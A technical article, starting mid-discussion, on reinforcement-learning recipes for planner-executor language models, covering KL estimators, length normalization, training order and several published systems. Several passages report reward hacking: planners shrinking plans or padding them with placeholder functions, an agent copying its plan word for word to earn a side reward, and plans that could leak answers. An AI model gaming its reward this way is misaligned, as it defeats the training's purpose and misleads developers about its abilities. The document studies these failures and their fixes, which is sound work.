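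*Beyond Precision* reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, the corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse, and a learning-rate schedule worked better. The two findings needn't conflict, since a correction that works in one setting may fail in a longer or less stable run.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the difference between a token's training and inference probabilities behaves like a shift in its log-odds, and that the size of this shift varies little with the token's probability. A shift of $\ln2$ doubles the odds, which gives a probability ratio of 1.98 for a token with a probability of 1% but only 1.05 for one at 90%. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore mainly affects low-probability tokens. Capping the shift instead gave the highest average score over five benchmarks on three mixture-of-experts models, which send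 each token through only part of the network.

Another option is to reduce the difference at its source. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's output layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, which raised the ceiling of their early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. In the complete recipe, the change had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

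All of this evidence comes from single-level training. With a frozen executor, only the plan's tokens need correcting, because the executor's probabilities don't enter the gradient and a plan's value is the executor's success rate with that plan on the software that runs the executor.

Rejecting samples requires more care when the executor is trainable. Suppose failed executions tend to be longer, so a filter rejects half of them and none of the successes. Plan A's average reward then rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and plan B's from 0.40 to 0.57, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.32. The filter should therefore remove executions from the executor's loss but keep their rewards in the plan's average.

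### Dividing by length

The gradient of the expected reward adds up the scores of all the tokens. GRPO divides each attempt's sum by its length, so long attempts don't dominate the update. If the plan and execution form one text, the plan's contribution to the update then depends on the length of the execution.

Suppose both plans in the example have 50 tokens, executions of A take 950 tokens and executions of B take 150. The attempts have 1,000 and 200 tokens, so GRPO gives each draw of A a fifth of the weight it gives each draw of B. With a baseline of 0.5 and the short attempt's weight set to 1, the planner's average gradient changes as follows:

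| Rule | From plan A | From plan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Divide by total length | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The better plan gets less credit because it leads to more work. Another distortion arises if failures take longer than successes. Suppose that under either plan a success takes 150 tokens and a failure takes 950. Plan B's average advantage should be −0.1, but after weighting it is $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.5\times0.2=+0.14$. The long failures get so little weight that, on average, drawing the worse plan makes it more probable, even though most draws of it fail.

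Averaging the plan's tokens and the execution's tokens separately makes a plan token's weight independent of the execution's length. Each plan token has a weight of 1/50, which is 19 times the weight of an execution token in A (1/950) and three times the weight of one in B. With two separate models, this mainly changes the size of their steps, but with shared parameters it shifts the whole update toward planning. The executor's gradient also remains uneven, because a token in a long execution still gets less weight than one in a short execution.

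Summing the token losses at each level and dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length, avoids both problems. Using the same constant for both levels preserves the gradient's direction, though different constants can be used to give one level more weight. Normalization also matters in GSPO, because differentiating its ratio brings back a factor of $1/|y|$.

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in all the attempts at a problem, so every attempt in the group has the same divisor and short executions don't favor one plan over another. Khatri and colleagues found that this rule had a higher performance ceiling than averaging within each attempt or over the whole batch, again with a single-level policy.

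### The KL penalty

Clipping limits the change from one batch. A KL penalty limits the total change from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two, and training maximizes the reward minus a multiple $\beta$ of it:

$$J-\beta D,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

For a planner with a frozen executor, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{q(z)/\beta}$. In the example, with the starting planner as the reference, plan A's probability rises to 95% when $\beta=0.1$ but only to 48% when $\beta=0.4$.

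The chain rule splits the divergence by level:

$$D=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{plan}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)}\right]}_{\text{execution}}.$$

If both levels drift equally per token, a 500-token execution contributes ten times as much to the total drift as a 50-token plan, so the total is a poor measure of the planner's drift. It is better to record the two parts separately, and to use two values of $\beta$ if only one level needs restraining.

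Qu and colleagues use the penalty to make the solver depend on its plan. In training, they include some problems without a plan and set the reward for those to zero, so only the penalty acts on them and the solver's unaided behavior stays near the reference. To earn more reward, the solver has to make better use of plans. In ablations without their easy-to-hard curriculum, the solver scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 with plans using this method, compared with 37.1% when they left out the problems without plans and 36.5% when they rewarded them normally. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that the method helps.

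### KL in the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract the sampled log-ratio from the reward, or add an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiate it. Write $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The three common estimates are

$$\text{K1}=\ell,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad \text{K3}=w-1+\ell.$$

K1 and K3 both average to $D$, and K3 is never negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. The table shows how large the error is in the two-plan example, where the reference planner picks plan A 25% of the time. It gives the average gradient of each penalty when the current planner picks plan A 50% or 99% of the time. A positive number means the penalty pushes the planner back toward the reference.

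| Estimate and place | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.740 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.684 |

Differentiating K1 leaves only the score, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without holding the policy near the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped. This is almost the same gradient near the reference, but farther away it is much too large and comes mostly from rare draws. At 99%, the 1 draw in 100 that picks plan B contributes 73, and the others contribute almost nothing.

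Putting K3 in the reward is worse. Plan B has become rare, so it receives a penalty of about 70, which makes it even rarer and moves the planner further from the reference.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) observed the spikes in practice when training diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of from left to right. K3 in the loss made training severely unstable, while K2 kept the gradient's size steady. The test was single-level and used whole-text ratios, which make large values of $w$ more likely than single-token ratios do. GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss, and Qu and colleagues' "low variance kl" setting is usually another name for K3. Their coefficient was small (0.001), so the error may not have mattered.

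According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for fresh samples, but no common choice gives one for old samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says that K2's bias with old samples is generally smaller than that of K1 or K3 in the loss. It also gives a formula with K3's value and K2's gradient, which is useful because K2's value is a poor measure of the divergence.

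Planning gives another reason to put the penalty in the reward. The planner affects the execution part of $D$ because the executor stays closer to its reference under some plans than under others. A penalty in the reward credits the plan with this effect, but a loss that sums separate per-token estimates omits it, even if every estimate is K2. The drawback is that the penalty, like any small side reward, creates nonzero advantages in groups where every attempt had the same outcome.

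Many large runs, including those of Khatri and colleagues, now use no KL penalty. The penalty is less necessary with an automatic answer checker than with a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit by drifting into texts that the reward model scores too highly.

### Entropy and gradient norm

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out. Like the divergence, entropy splits into a plan part and an execution part, and the part with the longer text usually contributes most of the total. The bonus may also just preserve different wordings of one plan rather than different plans. Qu and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001 for their solver.

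Decugis and colleagues found that entropy fell substantially in whichever level they trained and hardly changed in the other. Falling entropy isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. It fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' runs, and they concluded from runs with different batch sizes that entropy doesn't always predict performance.

Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole update if its length exceeds a limit, which Decugis and colleagues set at 1. This protects against rare spikes but introduces bias if updates constantly exceed the limit. In the two-plan example without a baseline, limiting each single-sample gradient to 0.25 would cut the large contributions from plan A's successes and change the average from +0.075 to −0.025, so the average update would make the worse plan more likely. Averaging over the batch before clipping makes this unlikely. When the planner and executor are separate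 models, each needs its own limit, or a spike in the executor's gradient will shrink the planner's step too.

### A default configuration

These starting values come mostly from single-level experiments and the calculations above. The cap of 2 is a guess that can be adjusted, since CISPO works with a range of caps.

| Setting | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age of samples | At most 4 to 8 updates, with stored token log-probabilities | Generation and training can overlap, and ratios stay close to 1 |
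| Ratio | Current trainer probability divided by stored sampler probability, per token | One ratio covers both old samples and numerical differences |
| Clipping | CISPO with a cap of 2 at both levels | No token loses its gradient, and there is less to tune than with DAPO |
| Frozen executor | No ratio and no rejection of executions | Its probabilities don't enter the gradient, and rejection would bias plan values |
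| Output layer | 32-bit precision in both programs | It reduces the numerical difference at its source |
| Advantage | Subtract leave-one-out means without dividing by the standard deviation | Division magnifies noise in plan values |
| Length | Sum over tokens, then divide by the same constant for both levels | A plan's push doesn't depend on the length of its execution |
| KL penalty | None with an automatic checker; otherwise K1 in the reward, with a coefficient for each level | The gradient is unbiased for fresh samples and credits plans for later drift |
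| Entropy | No bonus; record it for each level | A bonus may only preserve different wordings |
| Gradient norm | Limit of 1 for each model; record how often it applies | It stops rare spikes, but constant clipping would cause bias |
| Learning rate | Lower it if the numerical difference starts to grow | Corrections alone sometimes only delay a collapse |

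## Training the planner and the executor together

Clipping and penalties limit how far one policy moves in a single update, but when the planner and the executor both learn, even a small update to one changes the other's task. This is known as the moving-target problem. The value of a plan changes as the executor learns, and the planner determines which plans the executor practices.

### What goes out of date

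Suppose the executor in the two-plan example is trainable, with one logit for its success rate under each plan. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises plan A's success rate from 0.800 to 0.806 and plan B's from 0.400 to 0.444. Plan B's rate rises more, mainly because the planner samples it three times as often. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 0.40 to 0.36.

This causes problems for anything the program stores, such as a critic, a table of success rates or a judge trained on past outcomes. After that single step, stored plan values would already overstate the gap by 10%. A gradient estimated from fresh samples avoids this bias because the plan term and the execution term are both correct at the current parameters.

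Even with exact gradients, training can settle on plans that suit only the executor's current abilities. In a variant of the example, the executor starts with a success rate of 30% on plan A and 40% on plan B, and practice can raise these rates to 90% and 50% respectively. If the planner trains first, its gradient is $0.1875\times(0.3-0.4)=-0.019$, so it moves toward B. The executor then gets almost no practice with A, and the system ends up near 50%. If the executor trains first, on the planner's original mixture of plans, the planner's gradient becomes $0.1875\times(0.9-0.5)=+0.075$ and the system can reach 90%.

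Once the planner always chooses B, training only one level won't lead it to choose A. Switching to A would lower the reward, and the executor gets no training on A because the planner never chooses it. Training both levels at once can also leave the planner always choosing B if it learns faster than the executor.

### Who trains when

The simplest way to stop the target from moving is to freeze the executor. The other systems here differ in what they train first and in whether the two levels share parameters:

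| System | Models | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Intelligence Agent | Two | Executor, then planner |
| DecompRL | Two copies of one model | Planner, then executor |
| WebAnchor | One | Plan tokens, then the whole attempt |
| RLAD | Two | Planner from stored samples, executor from fresh ones |
| CoDA | One | Both at once |

The first system, described in *Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), is a research agent that answers questions about text and images by searching. Qiao, Meng and colleagues train a 7-billion-parameter executor to follow plans from a frozen planner, then freeze the executor and train an 8-billion-parameter planner. They call this schedule alternating, but it goes through these two stages only once. While the agent is in use, they continue to update only the planner.

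The planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the planner getting its feedback indirectly, through the executor's results. That fits the variance calculations, where chance in execution accounts for much of the noise. But the two rewards aren't quite comparable, because 30% of the executor's reward is for valid tool calls and correct formatting, which are probably easier to learn than correct answers.

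The trained planner outperformed an untrained one with 32 billion parameters by an average of 2.4 points on seven image-and-text benchmarks and 1.7 points on four text benchmarks. Updating it during use, with feedback on each batch of test questions after the agent had attempted them, added another 2.6 and 3.2 points. None of the ablations reverses the training order or trains the planner and the executor at the same time, so these results support training the planner but don't show whether to do it before, after or alongside the executor.

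Qiao and colleagues also replaced the executor with commercial models, which they couldn't train. On LiveVQA, a test with questions about recent images, the system raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.9 points, Gemini 3 Flash's by 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.8. These gains include the effect of a memory of past attempts, but they show that the approach can work with a frozen executor whose probabilities are unknown.

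### Two stages in one model

*WebAnchor* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single web-browsing model in two stages. The first stage trains the model only on its opening plan, masking every later token. The reward comes from a language model that scores the plan on six criteria, such as whether it covers every condition in the question. The second stage trains the model on the whole attempt, including the plan, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

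To measure how much the first step matters, they took questions that the model only sometimes answered correctly, fixed either a correct or an incorrect first step, and sampled eight continuations. Success was 24% to 31% lower after an incorrect first step, depending on the benchmark. In the terms used here, plan values for the same question differed a lot, which gives a planner something to learn from.

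The table shows the percentage success rates of a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Training | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the whole attempt | 44.0 | 65.0 |
| Plan stage only, scored plans | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Both stages, 0/1 reward in each | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| Both stages, scored plans in the first | 46.0 | 67.5 |

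Training in stages brought no clear gain by itself, since the third row is about the same as the first. The scored plans produced the better result. With a 7-billion-parameter model, both changes helped. Two-stage training raised the success rate in one attempt from 6.3% to 9.3%, and adding scored plans raised it to 11.6%.

Yu and colleagues report that training only the plan gave the best scores on two of the three plan measures, but the lowest success rate in the table. This may be because the planner and the executor share parameters. An update from the plan tokens also changes how the model executes, and the first-stage gradient has no term for that effect.

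### Updating both levels at once

CoDA updates planning and execution together, using one reward for the whole attempt. This keeps the two levels adapted to each other and needs no schedule, but it makes credit assignment noisier. As the baseline calculations showed, a lucky success with plan B reinforces both the execution and the poor plan.

Direct comparisons so far favor alternating between training the planner and training the executor. HiMAC did worse when it updated both levels at once, and DecompRL's joint run failed. But HiPER trains all its decisions at once, computing a separate advantage for each kind, and gets strong results. So joint training can work, though it seems to need separate credit for each level.

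### RLAD: paying the planner for the solver's success

RLAD, which Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers published in October 2025, trains a planner to write short pieces of advice for a mathematics problem, called abstractions, such as a useful technique, a lemma or a warning about a common mistake. One problem was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The planner advised representing each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors, so that the condition becomes a requirement on the largest exponent of each prime.

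A separate model, the solver, reads the problem and the advice and writes a solution. The planner's reward is the solver's expected success rate given the advice, which is the plan value $q(z)$. Qu and colleagues identify three ways this reward can fail.

**The planner can put the answer in the plan.** A plan that contains the correct answer has a value close to 1, so the reward favors it over any plan that only gives a hint. After training, the planner doesn't know the answer, and a solver that has learned to copy answers from plans would copy the planner's mistakes. Qu and colleagues instruct the planner not to reveal the solution and use a language model to check that it hasn't. For the advice in their initial study, they also gave a model the advice without the problem and confirmed that it never produced the right answer in 16 attempts. This test detects a stated answer but could miss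 a plan that works through all but the last step, because a model that hasn't seen the problem may not know which step remains.

**The solver is too weak or too strong.** If the solver always fails or always succeeds, every plan has the same value and the planner learns nothing. Near those extremes, the planner's gradient is small. If the two plans in the running example had values of 0.99 and 0.97, it would be 0.004 instead of 0.075. Qu and colleagues sort the training problems by the original model's success rate and train the solver on easy problems first, then on medium ones.

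**The solver ignores the plan.** If the solver learns to solve problems without a plan, it earns the same reward whatever the plan contains, and the values of different plans converge again. The remedy is to set the reward to zero on problems given without a plan, so that only the KL penalty acts on the solver's unaided behavior.

The penalty was meant to keep the solver's accuracy without plans near its original 33.75% on AIME 2025, but that accuracy rose to 38.04%. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, which was probably too small to stop what the solver learned with plans from carrying over to problems it solved without them. The higher accuracy is welcome, but it means the solver was under less pressure to depend on plans than intended.

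### Why the planner trained offline

Qu and colleagues first used supervised training to teach the planner to write abstractions. A stronger model, o4-mini, summarized several attempts at each problem into advice, and they kept only the advice that raised another model's success rate. The solver did not need supervised training first, because the Qwen3 model they started from could already use advice well.

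They then wanted to train both levels with reinforcement learning, but running the solver for every new plan would have taken more compute than they had. Solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long in training. At that length, estimating the value of four plans from 16 solutions each takes about a million tokens per problem.

The planner therefore learned by rejection fine-tuning, which samples a batch of plans, measures the solver's success with each, and trains the planner on the successful ones as if they were correct examples. This resembles REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for a good plan and 0 for a bad one, but it has no baseline, and these weights go out of date as the solver improves. Only the solver, trained with DAPO, learned from fresh samples. RLAD is good evidence for the reward and for training a solver on plans, but it doesn't test the online planner gradient derived earlier.

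### What RLAD achieved

The comparison on AIME 2025 starts from Qwen3-1.7B and includes a version trained with DAPO on the same problems without plans. Each figure is the percentage of solutions that were correct. For the last column, Qu and colleagues generated four plans per problem and counted only the plan with the best results.

| Solver | No plan | Average of four plans | Best of four plans |
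|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.75 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
| DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 39.79 |
| RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 48.33 |

Training the solver alone can make it worse at using plans. In the DAPO row, the solver's accuracy without a plan rose by four points, but plans now lowered its accuracy by three points, whereas they had helped the original model. RLAD's solver gained 4.4 points from an average plan.

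The last column overstates what a user would get, because choosing the best plan requires knowing the answers. The competition also has only 30 problems, so 4.4 points equals 1.3 problems. On two other mathematics benchmarks, plans improved RLAD's solver by only 1.1 and 1.3 points. The paper's introduction claims an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but the increase from 37.92 to 42.45 is a relative gain of 12%, and even the best-plan figure is only 27% higher.

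Most of the improvement in the ablations came from the order of the problems. Removing the easy-to-medium curriculum lowered the solver's score with an average plan by five points, while the zeroed reward changed it by about one point. The learning signal from the curriculum therefore seems to have mattered more than discouraging the solver from ignoring plans.

The planner's advice also helped o4-mini, a much stronger solver that was not used to train the planner. The solver's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%, which suggests that the plans contained useful mathematics and not just phrasing that suited one small model.

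Qu and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. They first gave it light supervised training on examples of both, but during reinforcement learning it quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions. They leave the reason open. One possibility is that the two terms of the shared gradient were imbalanced, since a solution has far more tokens than a plan.

### More plans or more solutions

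A system that makes many attempts at a problem can sample more plans or more solutions for each plan. Qu and colleagues compared $n$ plans with $n$ solutions each against $n^2$ solutions from the DAPO model without plans, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. For $n=16$, the method with plans solved 71% of problems and the method without them solved 65%. For $n=256$, the figures were 87% and 82%. The two methods used differently trained models, so the gap reflects both the training and the use of plans.

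A second experiment used RLAD alone and varied the split between $m$ plans and $k$ solutions per plan. At large budgets, adding plans helped more than adding solutions, which agrees with the earlier result that new plans do at least as well on average as repeats of one plan.

Some of the published curves, however, don't compare equal budgets. They hold $m(k-k_0)$ constant to discount attempts that only fix small errors, so each additional plan adds $k_0$ uncounted solutions. With a nominal budget of 16 and $k_0=8$, sixteen plans would use 144 solutions and a single plan only 24. The curve for $k_0=0$ is a fair comparison, and plans also did better there.

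### Joint training in DecompRL

Decugis and colleagues normally train DecompRL's two levels in turn. When they tried training both at once with a 32-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed, meaning the outputs lost nearly all their variety.

DecompRL attributes the failure of joint training to unclear credit and an excess of executor samples. Its settings produce up to 384 separately written functions for every eight plans, so if the loss simply averages over samples, the planner contributes as little as 2% of it. Averaging the planner and executor losses separately would remove this imbalance, but the ablation doesn't include such a run. It therefore shows only that this form of joint training failed.

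Experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that the planner was the bottleneck. Skipping the executor's training didn't lower the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts. Adding executor training after 15,000, 18,000 or 21,000 planner steps gave some of the best checkpoints, but the differences were within the noise.

Decugis and colleagues also trained a planner and an executor separately, each with the original model in the other role, and then tested different pairs of checkpoints. The best pair combined a planner trained for 21,000 steps with an executor trained for 3,000. This may be another case of the moving-target problem, in which an executor trained for a long time on the original model's plans becomes less suited to a trained planner's plans.

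DecompRL trains the planner first and the Memory Intelligence Agent trains the executor first, and each order suits its executor. DecompRL's executor is a general language model that can already write a function from a clear description, so the planner can start learning from its results immediately. The Memory Intelligence Agent's executor first had to learn to use search tools and follow a plan, because until then its failures were weak evidence about the quality of the plans.

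### Plans that shrink

During DecompRL's training, the planner wrote plans with fewer and fewer functions. Decugis and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

Maximizing average success can favor small plans that do worse in a large search. In the earlier example with six functions, one program in 64 passes, or 1.6%. If a plan with a single function works 3% of the time, its average reward is almost twice as high. But with eight versions of each function, the six-function plan has a 98% chance of producing at least one correct program, compared with 22% for the single-function plan. DecompRL's soft maximum weakens the preference for small plans, but the plans still shrank.

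The loss mattered when the models sampled many plans. Among models that solved similar numbers of problems with ten plans each, Decugis and colleagues found that the average number of functions per plan, rather than the number of problems solved, predicted which would do best with 100 plans.

Rewarding the planner for including more functions also led to reward hacking. A plan from a trained model shows how easily a planner could earn such a bonus. The problem was to find the smallest number, at least as large as a given one, whose binary digits are all 1. The plan listed six functions, but its main function called only two of the others. Another was a placeholder "for any additional logic". Decugis and colleagues recommend alternating between training the planner and training the executor, which they say can delay the shrinkage.

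### Learning to plan by reinforcement learning alone

For each sub-question in its plan, the search agent in *Plan Before Search*, a May 2026 paper, reasons, searches and then summarizes the documents it found. The paper tried to teach this behavior by reinforcement learning alone, with the same reward for every model, and found that most models failed. It gives three conditions for success:

- **Enough initial entropy.** An instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started with an entropy of about 0.06 and stayed there. It wrote plans in the right format, but its reasoning had little to do with the sub-questions. The base version of the same model started at about 0.5 and learned to plan.
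- **Stable training.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained normally for about 50 steps. Its entropy then rose above 2.5, its outputs lost their format, and the reward disappeared.
- **The necessary sub-skills.** The base Qwen2.5 model succeeded when it learned to summarize documents before it learned to plan. In the reverse order, its score briefly reached 0.55 and then fell to 0.10.

The evidence for these conditions is limited because the detailed analysis compares only four runs. The second condition also describes the failure more than its cause, since nothing measured before training predicts which model will become unstable. The third condition has the strongest support, because the same model succeeded in one order and failed in the other.

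The reward caused a different collapse. If an answer shared no words with the correct one, the agent could still earn up to 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for agreement between its plan and its reasoning, which the program measured by counting shared words. Around step 90, the agent began copying the plan into its reasoning word for word, and its score fell from 0.6 to 0.1.

Such a small side reward could have this effect because the training used GRPO, which magnifies side rewards in groups where every answer is wrong. The fix was to give full credit for any agreement score above 0.25, so that further copying earned no extra reward. Training then stayed stable.

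### Supervised warm-up

The paper's remedy for the models that couldn't learn to plan from reward alone was a short period of supervised training on examples of planning. The examples came from the base Qwen2.5 model, which had learned through reinforcement learning. Only attempts with the right format and a correct answer were kept, and these were balanced by number of searches. Each target model trained on 4,500 of them, then had 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

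This worked for all 12 models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. After the warm-up, the entropy of the eight runs shown was between 0.12 and 0.28. On questions that require several searches, the agents' accuracy was on average 5.3 percentage points higher than that of agents trained to search and summarize without a plan. That average includes one model whose comparison run failed to train.

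The warm-up also helped a 7-billion-parameter model that at first seemed not to need it. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's validation accuracy reached 40.5% around step 100 and then collapsed. The best checkpoint from that run had an average test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 46.1% with the warm-up. A small number of warm-up examples gave most of the benefit. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, 1,500 examples gave 42.3% and 4,500 gave 43.0%.

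When a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, wrote the 4,500 attempts, accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average over three target models, and later reinforcement learning often collapsed for two of them. The paper's explanation is that a small model can't reliably reproduce the larger one's style of reasoning, so supervised training leaves it in an unstable state even though the examples are correct.

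### Finding the cause of a failed run

The average reward can rise while the planner learns nothing, so each level should also be tested separately. The most useful test is to run the executor on the same problems with the planner's own plan, with no plan, and with a plan written for a different problem. If all three success rates are equal, the plans make no difference. If only the plan for a different problem lowers success, the plan affects the executor, but the planner's own plans are no better than having none. With 400 runs of each kind and success rates near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of 0.035.

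In a related check, Qu and colleagues asked o4-mini whether a solution followed a given plan. Solutions matched their own plan more often than an unrelated one. This shows that the solver followed its plans, but not that the plans helped. For example, plans made the results of DAPO's solver worse.

Entropy and gradient norm are informative only if the program records them separately for the planner and the executor. In a shared model, this requires computing the plan and execution terms separately on an occasional batch. A planner gradient of exactly zero usually means the code has left the plan's tokens out of the loss, or rewards were equal within every group. A nonzero norm doesn't prove the planner has anything to learn. If plans A and B both succeeded half the time, the true gradient would be zero, but single-sample gradients would still have a typical size of 0.22 with a baseline of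 0.5.

Splitting the batch into two independent halves separates signal from noise. If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are the planner's gradient estimates from the two halves, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1\cdot\hat g_2]=\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2,$$

because independent noise cancels on average. A product that stays near zero over many batches means that the planner is receiving little or no signal.

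| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, but the planner's gradient is exactly zero | The loss excludes the plan's tokens | Record the gradient norm for each level; run the two-plan example | Add the plan term |
| Success is the same with another problem's plan | The executor ignores its plan | Swap plans, and also run without a plan | Train the executor on plans; give no reward on prompts without one |
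| Plans affect success but lower it | The executor trained without plans, or the plans are poor | Try the same plans with the original executor | Include plans in the executor's training |
| The planner's gradient is only noise | The executor nearly always succeeds or fails | Check success rates by problem; compare the two half-batches | Choose problems of medium difficulty |
| Success jumps as plans begin to contain results | The plan gives away the answer | Search the plan for the answer; give a model the plan without the problem | Reject such plans before training on them |
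| Plans have fewer and fewer parts | Small plans have higher average success | Record the number of parts and success at a large budget | Reward success over many attempts; alternate the levels; avoid a bonus for size |
| The execution repeats the plan word for word | A side reward for agreement | Measure the overlap; record answer accuracy separately | Stop increasing the side reward above a threshold |
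| Entropy is near zero from the start | The model has too little variety to explore | Measure each level's entropy before training | Warm up on filtered examples from a similar model |
| Entropy surges and the format breaks | An unstable starting model | Record the share of valid outputs | Return to an earlier checkpoint and warm up |
| Entropy collapses when both levels train | One level supplies most of the samples | Compare entropy and gradient norm between levels | Average each level's loss separately, or train them in turn |
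| The planner gets worse as the executor improves | Stored plan values are out of date | Rerun a random sample of plans with the current executor | Renew the values, or freeze the executor while the planner trains |
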